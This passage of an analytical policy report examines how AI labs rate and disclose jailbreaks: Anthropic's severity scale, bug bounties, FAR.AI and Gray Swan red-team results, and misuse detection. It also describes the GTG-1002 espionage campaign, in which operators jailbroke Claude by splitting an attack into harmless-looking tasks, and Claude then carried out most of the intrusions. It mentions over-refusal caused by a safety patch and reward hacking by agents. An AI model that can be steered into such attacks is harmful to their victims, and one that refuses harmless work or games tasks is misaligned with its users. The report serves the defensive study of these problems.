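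On a scale like that, however, a score of 0 on one factor doesn't lower the total, even when it should mean that the jailbreak poses no danger. A famous prompt that made a model recite beginners' tutorials on every kind of attack would score points for breadth, ease and discoverability, even though it helped nobody. Anthropic prevents this by ending the scoring if the capability gain is 0 and rating the jailbreak CJS-0.

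Mitchell described an example from each end of the scale. The CJS-0 example was a kind of SQL injection found in common tutorials. An SQL injection is an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. The CJS-4 example was a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

Adding the scores causes another problem. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere has the same total as one with a gain of 1 and three points spread over the other axes. The first might hand a single attacker an exploit that almost nobody else could write, while the second might be a mildly useful trick. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level when they think the calculation understates the real risk. Its reasons for doing so include:

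- an output so severe that it demands a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable
- a jailbreak that the company cannot mitigate soon
- a jailbreak that becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed ones

Assessors may not lower the level below the calculated one. This is a sensible restriction on a company reluctant to admit a serious failure, but it applies only after the scoring. A company that wanted a low level could still give the jailbreak too low a score on each axis, especially capability gain, where a 0 alone determines the level.

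### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrated capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in log4j, the software many Java programs use to log their activity. According to *Log4shell*, the flaw originated in a 2013 user request for a feature that would let log4j look things up through other services while writing logs. In December 2021, people discovered that a specially written piece of text could make log4j contact an outside server and run code, so an attacker who got a program to log that text could run commands on the machine.

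Anthropic imagined someone jailbreaking an AI model to find the Log4Shell flaw. It assumed that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something valuable and would have rated as severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of 0 and rate CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

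This seems right as a guide to what an AI company should worry about. Blocking a model from finding Log4Shell today would do almost nothing to stop attackers, who can run a free scanner, and it would inconvenience people checking their own systems. But despite the CJS-0 rating, a server that nobody has patched since 2021 is as exposed to Log4Shell as it was then.

### The Amazon finding as an illustration

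The scale did not exist on 12 June, but the facts that came out later are enough to roughly score the Amazon finding. These scores are illustrative and unofficial.

| Axis | Published facts | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one exploit | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several vulnerabilities | Above 0 |
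| Ease of weaponisation | Anthropic's staff called the bypass simple, though the model wrote exploit code in only one case | Probably moderate or high |
| Discoverability | Amazon had found it by two days after launch and reported it privately; the press soon described it in outline | Probably moderate or high |

Because the capability gain is 0, the result is CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. Without the stopping rule, the finding might have received a middling rating because it was fairly easy to find and use. It may have looked about that serious to officials, who heard that outsiders had quickly got past the safeguards of a very dangerous model.

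The CJS-0 result depends on scoring what the researchers obtained rather than what the technique might have obtained. Anthropic's tests left open whether the technique also works on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. If it does, the capability gain could be 3 or 4. Anthropic defines capability gain by how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which suggests scoring the output, but breadth is a property of the technique. A careful assessor would probably try the technique on harder targets before settling on 0.

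It is also unclear whether officials could have argued for a higher level under the discretionary rule. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a level is open-ended, but its stopping rule seems to prevent any increase once the capability gain is 0. Without the stopping rule, officials might have argued for a higher level on the grounds that Anthropic had no quick fix for the jailbreak.

The scale probably would not have produced agreement in an afternoon, because testing other models takes time. But it might have focused the argument on the most important question, whether cheaper models could already do this. Both sides could have started those tests that Friday.

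### What a rating triggers

Anthropic plans to use the scale to calibrate its response to new jailbreaks, but it has described a specific response only for the most severe class. For those jailbreaks, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of this class was a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The company is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock.

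That promise covers when Anthropic will start work, but not when it will finish or whether it would take the model offline. Anthropic's explanation of the scale gives no measures or deadlines for the levels below critical. Anthropic has separately promised to tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks but has not linked that promise to a level, which would be easy to do.

Anthropic's example for the top class also fits the four axes poorly, because none of them measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. If a criminal gang developed a technique over several months, kept it secret and used it against a bank, the jailbreak would score low on discoverability, and an assessor would have to raise its level by hand to account for the attack. A technique that anyone could copy from a website might reach CJS-4 before it had been misused.

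A company can also reasonably do more than a rating requires. Anthropic patched the Amazon bypass even though the bypass would probably rate CJS-0. The company was trying to get its model back on sale at the time, so the patch reflects that pressure more than how it would normally handle such a report.

Severity alone is probably a poor guide to when a company should withdraw a model. If Anthropic could block a critical jailbreak within an hour, withdrawing Fable 5 for everyone might do more harm than good. A jailbreak rated only high, but with no fix expected soon, might justify withdrawal. The rule about jailbreaks without near-term mitigations partly accounts for this, but it combines how dangerous a jailbreak is with how hard it is to fix, and somebody deciding whether to withdraw a model would want to know each separately.

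### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The framework grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, with scope in place of breadth and ease of deployment in place of ease of weaponisation.

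The change of sponsor could matter more than any change of wording, because a scale that Anthropic wrote just after its own model had been withdrawn was likely to look self-serving. In Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had already named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as drafting partners, so the Forum's involvement mainly adds a way to reach OpenAI and Meta. But membership does not commit a company to using the scale, and the developers of Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi are not members.

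A common score would also be useful to the Forum, whose members already share information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. If one lab warned the others about a technique, they could use its severity score to decide how urgently to check their own models. They would still have to reassess the capability gain for each model, because a technique that unlocks something new in the strongest model may unlock nothing of value in a weaker one.

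### Comparison with CVSS

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. ProperSky's *What the 10 Means on a CVSS Score* gives the usual bands as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. Anthropic's five levels have the same names. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* described the June proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS and considered what AI companies could learn from the security industry's two decades of experience with such scores.

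The two systems treat time very differently. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the "Base" group of measurements covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. The "Threat" group covers things that change over time, and the "Environmental" group covers one user's own circumstances. A hospital can therefore adjust the shared base score for its own network.

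Log4Shell received a 10.0, the highest possible CVSS score, as Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) reported. Its base score stays the same even though scanners can now detect it, whereas a jailbreak that finds the same flaw falls to CJS-0. The two ratings are compatible because CVSS measures the danger of the flaw, and Anthropic's scale measures how much an AI model adds to what an attacker already has. But anyone who knows CVSS could easily misunderstand "CJS-0" next to "Log4Shell".

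CVSS uses worst-case values for threat and environmental measurements that nobody has filled in. An AI company could likewise treat capability gain as high until tests show otherwise. That would be safer and would give companies a reason to run the comparison quickly. It would also have given the Amazon finding a much higher provisional rating on 12 June, when Anthropic was trying to persuade officials that it was minor. If officials act on provisional ratings, such a rule could lead to more shutdowns over jailbreaks that turn out not to matter.

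Outsiders will also find jailbreaks harder to score than software flaws. A researcher can usually install the affected version of a program and reproduce the flaw years later. A hosted model gives different answers to the same prompt, and its provider can change the classifiers at any time, so another researcher may be unable to repeat the result a week later. To make a jailbreak score as easy to check, the company would have to record which version it tested, how many attempts succeeded and which other models it used for comparison.

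### The moving baseline

More worryingly, ratings that measure gain against existing tools may fall as the danger grows. Suppose Anthropic and a competitor each release a model that can break into a well-defended company network. When someone jailbreaks one model, the capability gain is large. When someone later jailbreaks the other, its developer can score the gain as low because attackers could already get the same help from the first. By the following year, both companies might rate such jailbreaks as informational, even though attackers would be far more capable than before either model existed.

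A defender of the scale could reply that it measures what fixing one jailbreak would achieve, and that blocking help in one model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere for free. This reply is strong when the alternative is an open-weight model, because nobody can recall one. Such models already answer many requests that closed ones refuse. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models for the company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

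Those figures suggest that open-weight models will set much of the baseline. As these models improve, jailbreaks of closed models will lose severity points even if the closed models' safeguards stay the same. However, the figures don't measure how useful the answers were, and a less capable model may comply but give bad advice.

The reply is weaker when the alternative is another hosted model with its own safeguards. Anthropic counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" among an attacker's existing tools, which could be read to include a competitor's model that attackers know how to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes tests in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. If a $300 jailbreak of Grok counts as an existing tool, other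 labs would be scoring their own failures against the weakest safeguards in the industry. If one technique worked on every lab's model, each lab could cite the others to justify a low score.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does the opposite in this last case, rating a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla set up to buy reports of flaws in AI models, also compares its score to CVSS. Its approach is useful for warning the whole industry, while Anthropic's is more useful to one company deciding what to fix first.

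Labs could avoid some of these problems by publishing two ratings, as CVSS in effect allows: a fixed rating of what the jailbroken model can do in absolute terms, and a dated rating of how much it adds to what other tools can do. An official could then see that a jailbreak unlocks something very dangerous even if it adds little today. Labs should probably also leave a competitor's guarded model out of the comparison unless a jailbreak for it is already public, since the competitor can still fix one that isn't.

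### Who decides the score

The company that sells the model also has most of the evidence about how dangerous a jailbreak is, and it has an interest in the answer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complained that labs listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Gleave has unusually good access to the labs as the leader of FAR.AI, which tests models for several of them before release.

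A public scale should make such disputes more useful, because a lab that disagrees with a researcher would have to say whether it disputes the capability gain, the breadth or something else, and the researcher could answer that point. But the scale does not establish who decides the final score, so "CJS-0" will often be a lab's opinion of its own model until someone else runs the comparison for capability gain. CAISI, or another body with access to several labs' models, could do this.

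Discretion could also work against a company. Whoever applies the scale can raise a level whenever the calculation seems to understate the risk, and that rule is broad enough to justify almost any higher rating. If a government adopted the scale and kept the rule, officials could call a jailbreak critical based on intelligence they would not share. In his letter, as Anthropic described it, Lutnick already asked the company to accept that a danger existed without giving the details.

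Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, to reduce these arguments. They also score the request and the response separately. This helps in cases like the Amazon finding, where the researchers' requests looked defensive but the model gave at least one answer that an attacker could use. Someone looking only at the requests would call the incident harmless, even though the exploit code alone might make it look serious.

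They also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Anthropic's scale rates only jailbreaks, so a company that judged its safeguards by CJS ratings alone could improve its record by blocking more harmless work. Anthropic's June patch had that side effect, which no severity score would have recorded.

### Harms other than cyberattacks

Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, although Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry. In launch week, before the scale existed, Pliny claimed to have obtained information on chemistry and explosives. The scale would not have covered those claims. This gap is serious because the worst outcome of a biological jailbreak could be much worse than that of most cyberattacks.

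Other scoring systems are broader. 0DIN's covers chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs, genetic manipulation and copyright violations (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Each part of the test gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produced, and these feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. However, the amount of prohibited content doesn't measure uplift, because a model that recites a dangerous procedure from an old textbook might score highly without telling an attacker anything new.

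FAR.AI's leaderboard also covers chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. This measure roughly combines Anthropic's ease and discoverability axes. It is useful for comparing labs' defences, but a cheap jailbreak may still give an attacker nothing of value.

In principle, Anthropic could extend its four axes to biology. Capability gain would again matter most, but breadth might deserve less weight, since a narrow jailbreak could be enough if it supplied the one step an expert was missing. The gain would be hard to measure. An assessor can give the same vulnerable program to several AI models and see within hours which of them write a working exploit, whereas nobody can safely check instructions for a biological weapon by following them. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise before launch was one substitute,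 but it produced only a tentative result, and a company could hardly organise such an exercise in the hours after someone reports a jailbreak.

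## How outside researchers report jailbreaks and test the labs

Companies often learn about jailbreaks from people outside the company. In August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, though Anthropic was about to test one, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some jailbreaks, but a researcher's options still depend on which company made the model and on whether the jailbreak concerns biology or hacking.

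### From report to fix at Anthropic

Anthropic pays researchers for universal jailbreaks, such as a way to get its newest model to answer almost any question about biological weapons. It runs this bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biology questions for testing their jailbreaks and free access to the model with its live classifiers.

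Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic decides the amount using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants may say that they belong to the programme, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish what they submit. It sets no deadline for fixing the jailbreaks they report.

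A researcher who doesn't want to sign can use a web form that Anthropic describes in *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. The form is open to anyone with a universal jailbreak related to biological threats, but Anthropic doesn't promise them payment or a reply.

The terms are much looser for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on 30 June, when it announced the model's return. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic also promised a round-the-clock team for its main reporting channels, which should at least stop urgent reports from going unread over a weekend.

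Anthropic took at most three weeks to build a new classifier in response to the Amazon finding. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and the classifier was ready by 30 June. But Anthropic had help from Amazon and the government, and its best model was off the market for most of that time. A lab would presumably take longer to act on a report from a lone researcher.

### Routes at the other companies

| Company and subject | Where a jailbreak report goes | Reward | Terms or reported experience |
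|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Bounty by application, or a public form | Up to $35,000 in the bounty | Bounty participants need consent to publish, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Open HackerOne programme | None | Researchers may publish once they agree the timing |
| OpenAI, biology | Bounty by application | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools inside its products | None | No acknowledgement of a "thumbs-down" report |
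| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | A safety email address | None | Only an automated reply to one serious report |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | None | No dedicated route |

OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent on 9 July and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. In the earlier version, a winner had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

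OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety problems. OpenAI (2026) launched the programme in March, inviting reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time but excluding jailbreaks. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. OpenAI therefore seems to have no equivalent of Anthropic's open programme for people who find cyber jailbreaks.

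OpenAI's stated reason, in the rules of its Bugcrowd security bounty, is that model safety issues are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly, and that they often need substantial research. Google similarly considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with content, though it pays for attacks that steal data or tamper with accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This position has some merit, because a patch for one technique may miss the next, but Anthropic did fix the Amazon bypass as a discrete problem.

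Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* have also excluded harms that people could already cause with other tools, such as finding flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's CJS scale has a similar stopping rule for jailbreaks that provide no capability gain.

### The complaint about severity, timetables and secrecy

Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, published the fullest criticism of these arrangements on 3 August. Barton-Cooper had used xAI's reporting route in October 2025, emailing the company about a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. The two also tried Google's feedback tools and found a way to report individual answers but not to describe a jailbreak method.

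Outside researchers object most to the companies' control over what happens after a report. A company grades the severity of its own model's failure, usually against a rubric that outsiders can't see, and decides when to update its safeguards. It also has a reason to assign a low grade, because it likes to advertise that its models withstood outside testing. The researcher has no one to appeal to and, after signing an NDA, can't complain in public.

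An NDA may also prevent a researcher from warning other companies. If one jailbreak works on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, it isn't clear whether a researcher who submits it to one company's bounty may then tell the other company. Testing for harmful outputs outside a bounty breaks the companies' usage policies, and the legal protection they offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

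Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, because a written record of a reported danger could later help prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this was the reason at xAI, where the email may have gone unread.

They attribute Anthropic's looser terms for cyber jailbreaks to pressure from the government after the June shutdown. The timing supports this explanation, but secrecy is also easier to justify in biology, where a leaked answer could help someone cause mass deaths, which can't be undone the way a software flaw can be patched.

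Their essay is strongest on NDAs and missing reporting channels, because anyone can check those claims against the companies' published rules. However, they overlook Anthropic's public biology form when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report. Their claim that labs unfairly dispute severity is harder to assess, because it rests mainly on their own experience and labs are sometimes right to call a finding minor, as Anthropic seems to have been about Amazon's.

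Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, does business with the companies he criticises. It tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI, and released models for governments, so it could gain from greater demand for outside testing. But it also has a reason not to offend its clients, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

### Their proposed remedy

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the labs to make four changes now:

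- limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected labs
- publish the severity rubric, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year, on cyber as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with each other

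The labs have since made a little progress on the rubric. Ferreira reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a common rating. Researchers could cite it as a standard in a dispute, but the proposal doesn't include a way to appeal.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, warn every affected lab at the same time, and set a deadline for a fix. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the labs, and release statistics on how long each lab took.

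Software security has had a centre for handling reports of flaws, CERT/CC, since 1988. It passes the reports to the affected companies and coordinates when everyone publishes. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if the labs choose to take part.

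A clearinghouse would directly address the problems of labs grading themselves and of warning several labs at once. But its collection of working, unfixed jailbreaks would be a prime target for theft by criminals and foreign governments. It would also need access to several labs' models to judge capability gain, so the labs could still weaken it by refusing to cooperate.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

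Outside researchers can also pressure the labs by testing their models and publishing a comparison. On 29 July, FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

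Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team used three rounds:

1. Each attack faced eight requests in each field. It advanced in a field if it worked on at least half of them.
2. The surviving attacks faced 24 new requests in that field, with the same pass mark.
3. Those that survived again faced all 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

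Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details. FAR.AI's staff then labelled a sample of 600 answers by hand. The graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts, so the published counts are probably too low.

| Model, tested in June and July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
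|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because a thousand failures show that successful attacks are rare in this pool but not whether any exist. FAR.AI tried other ways of estimating the costs, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

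Grok's results also varied by field. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its biology safeguards specifically.

The most likely explanation for the gap between the two pairs of models seems to be that Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent more than a year improving layered safeguards. The gap is too large for grading errors to explain. FAR.AI's work for OpenAI is also unlikely to have caused it, because every model faced the same pool of attacks.

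However, the zeros do not show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. These attacks take more resources but work better against strong safeguards. Five days later, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Xander Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from most of the frontier labs. In an earlier talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, he said the team had broken every frontier model it tested, although better safeguards had made this much harder.

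FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. It sent only harmful requests, so a company could score well by blocking far too much. Fable 5's wide safety margin may have helped its score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index meant to correct for this by measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

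### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested reliably produces practical help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Other developers already use the necessary defences in their products.

Failing the standard shows that a developer has left out protections its competitors have, though passing it does not show that a model is secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That seems reasonable, because a buyer can apply the same public test to every supplier. Developers might train their models to pass the test without making them much safer, although FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks and plans to update the standard.

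### Gray Swan's figures for November's models

AI models change so quickly that the July results are already out of date. Gray Swan, the company that ran Anthropic's bug bounty before Fable 5's launch, tests new models as they come out. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these results for three models released in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons: chance of a break per attempt | Biological weapons: chance of a break per attempt |
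|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Each percentage is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. An attempt can be a single message or a multi-turn conversation. The tracker also gives each model a percentage for "reward hacking" (how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks), which is unrelated to jailbreaks.

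Repeated attempts can make a break likely even when the success rate per attempt is low. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one break after 12 attempts at Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards, or 50 at GPT-6.2 Astra's. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and the company may ban the account. A low rate also gives the company more time to detect the attacker, since 50 suspicious conversations about chemical weapons should be easier to notice than 12.

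These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's because Gray Swan counts each break separately, while FAR.AI counted only techniques that worked on most of a field. A model could have a Gray Swan rate of 1.4% and no universal jailbreak.

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests, which also give researchers a permitted and sometimes paid way to attack models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the version of the contest that began in October. In one contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models between 16 and 27 November, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. About a quarter of the contestants broke a model at least once. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

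In a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK institute in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts and achieved 62,000 breaks, a rate of about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The fall to 2.8% is weak evidence of progress because the models and the forbidden tasks were different. The differences between models are more informative. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in the tracker's tests of AI agents.

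### When to publish a jailbreak that still works

In software security, a researcher normally tells the company privately, gives it a deadline and publishes when the deadline passes, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Anthropic follows this practice when its own models find flaws in other people's software. Its deadline is currently 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these targets:

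| Situation | When Anthropic aims to publish |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | After 30 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| Any other flaw | After 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | After 7 days |
| No reply within 15 days | Anthropic tells an outside coordinator, then publishes when the normal deadline passes |

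Anthropic can grant extensions, and it usually waits another 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. Under its ordinary security bounty, which covers flaws in its own computer systems, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish if they coordinate the timing. The company expects other software makers to accept deadlines that it does not accept for biology jailbreaks of its own models.

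The main argument for publishing is that a company may otherwise do nothing. Barton-Cooper had no obvious next step after xAI's automated reply, and a deadline would have given him one. Customers and officials also need to know whether a model's safeguards work. Keeping a jailbreak secret may achieve little if attackers already have it, which is quite likely for attacks built from public material.

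Publicizing a jailbreak doesn't always lead to a fix. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak of an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

There are also good reasons to treat a jailbreak more cautiously than a software flaw. Exploiting a software flaw usually takes some skill, but anyone can paste a prompt. When a researcher reveals an unfixed flaw in a web server, the server's owners can at least turn it off, but the possible victims of a chemical attack aided by a jailbreak can't protect themselves. Publishing a jailbreak also makes it easier to find and therefore more dangerous, which is why Anthropic's scale includes discoverability.

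Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing their results without the prompts. FAR.AI reported which models failed and how often, but removed details that could help an attacker. It sent the full report to the companies before the launch and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers.

If researchers withhold the prompt, the public can't check their claim. The launch-week argument over Pliny's screenshots had the same problem. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* predicted more such public disputes because AI has no formal disclosure process like the one for software flaws. An independent body could confirm jailbreaks by reproducing them privately, without releasing the prompts.

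A deadline therefore seems right for announcing that a jailbreak exists, but not for releasing a working prompt that gives real help with weapons capable of mass harm. Researchers should probably withhold such a prompt while it still works on any widely used model. They have little reason to wait if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools.

A company has less reason to keep a jailbreak secret once it has fixed the problem in a hosted model. Anthropic delays publishing the technical details of software flaws because users need time to install the patch, but a hosted model's provider can update its safeguards for everyone at once. The remaining danger is that the technique may still work on another company's model, and an NDA that stops the researcher from warning that company makes this worse.

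## Finding and stopping misuse after release

Someone who wants to use a jailbreak for crime won't report it, so the company has to notice the misuse in its own traffic, nearly all of which comes from people doing ordinary work.

### How a company notices an unreported jailbreak

An investigation often starts with an automated flag. An account that a safety classifier blocks 50 times in an afternoon deserves attention, even if the 51st attempt gets through. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists automated monitoring, employees and users as the sources of alerts under OpenAI's incident response plan.

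A successful jailbreak is one the safeguards failed to recognise, so reviewers look for patterns across many exchanges. For example, a user might ask which programs are running on a server, then how its login system works, then for help sorting a list of passwords. A system administrator might ask for any of these things. But if the user makes the same three requests about 20 different companies, it is probably an attack.

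According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks failed during use by the company's own staff in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and started reviewing whole sequences of actions, which it calls trajectory-level monitoring, before letting some staff use the model again.

Attackers can also split their work across several accounts. Investigators might connect the accounts through a shared payment card or internet address, or because one account continues a task another began. Stolen accounts are harder to detect because they belong to real businesses with a clean history, so the main clue is a change in behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company found in 2026 involved stolen business logins.

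Human investigators then have to decide whether the user is a criminal or an authorized professional tester, and who may have been harmed. They can ban the accounts, warn the victims, inform the authorities and use what they learned to build new detectors. Banning the first account immediately may prompt the attacker to switch to others that investigators haven't found, but waiting lets the attack continue.

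### The Claude Code espionage campaign

The best-documented case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

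The operators jailbroke Claude by misleading it about the purpose of the work and splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. No one outside Anthropic reported the jailbreak. The company says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few decisions along the way. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes checking the results.

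The group relied mostly on free, standard hacking tools, so the jailbreak probably gave it speed and scale rather than new techniques. Some passwords that Claude listed as obtained didn't work, and some findings it labeled important were already public, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to help analyse the large volume of data. Afterwards, it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

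The ten days cover only the investigation. The company did not disclose how long the group had been active before Anthropic detected it. That time would be a better measure of the company's monitoring. Some accounts may also have kept working for part of the ten days, because Anthropic found them one by one.

The report also omits technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other organisations could search for in their own records. Anthropic had a good reason not to name the victims, but it could probably have published some indicators without identifying anyone. It did inform industry partners, who may have received more detail.

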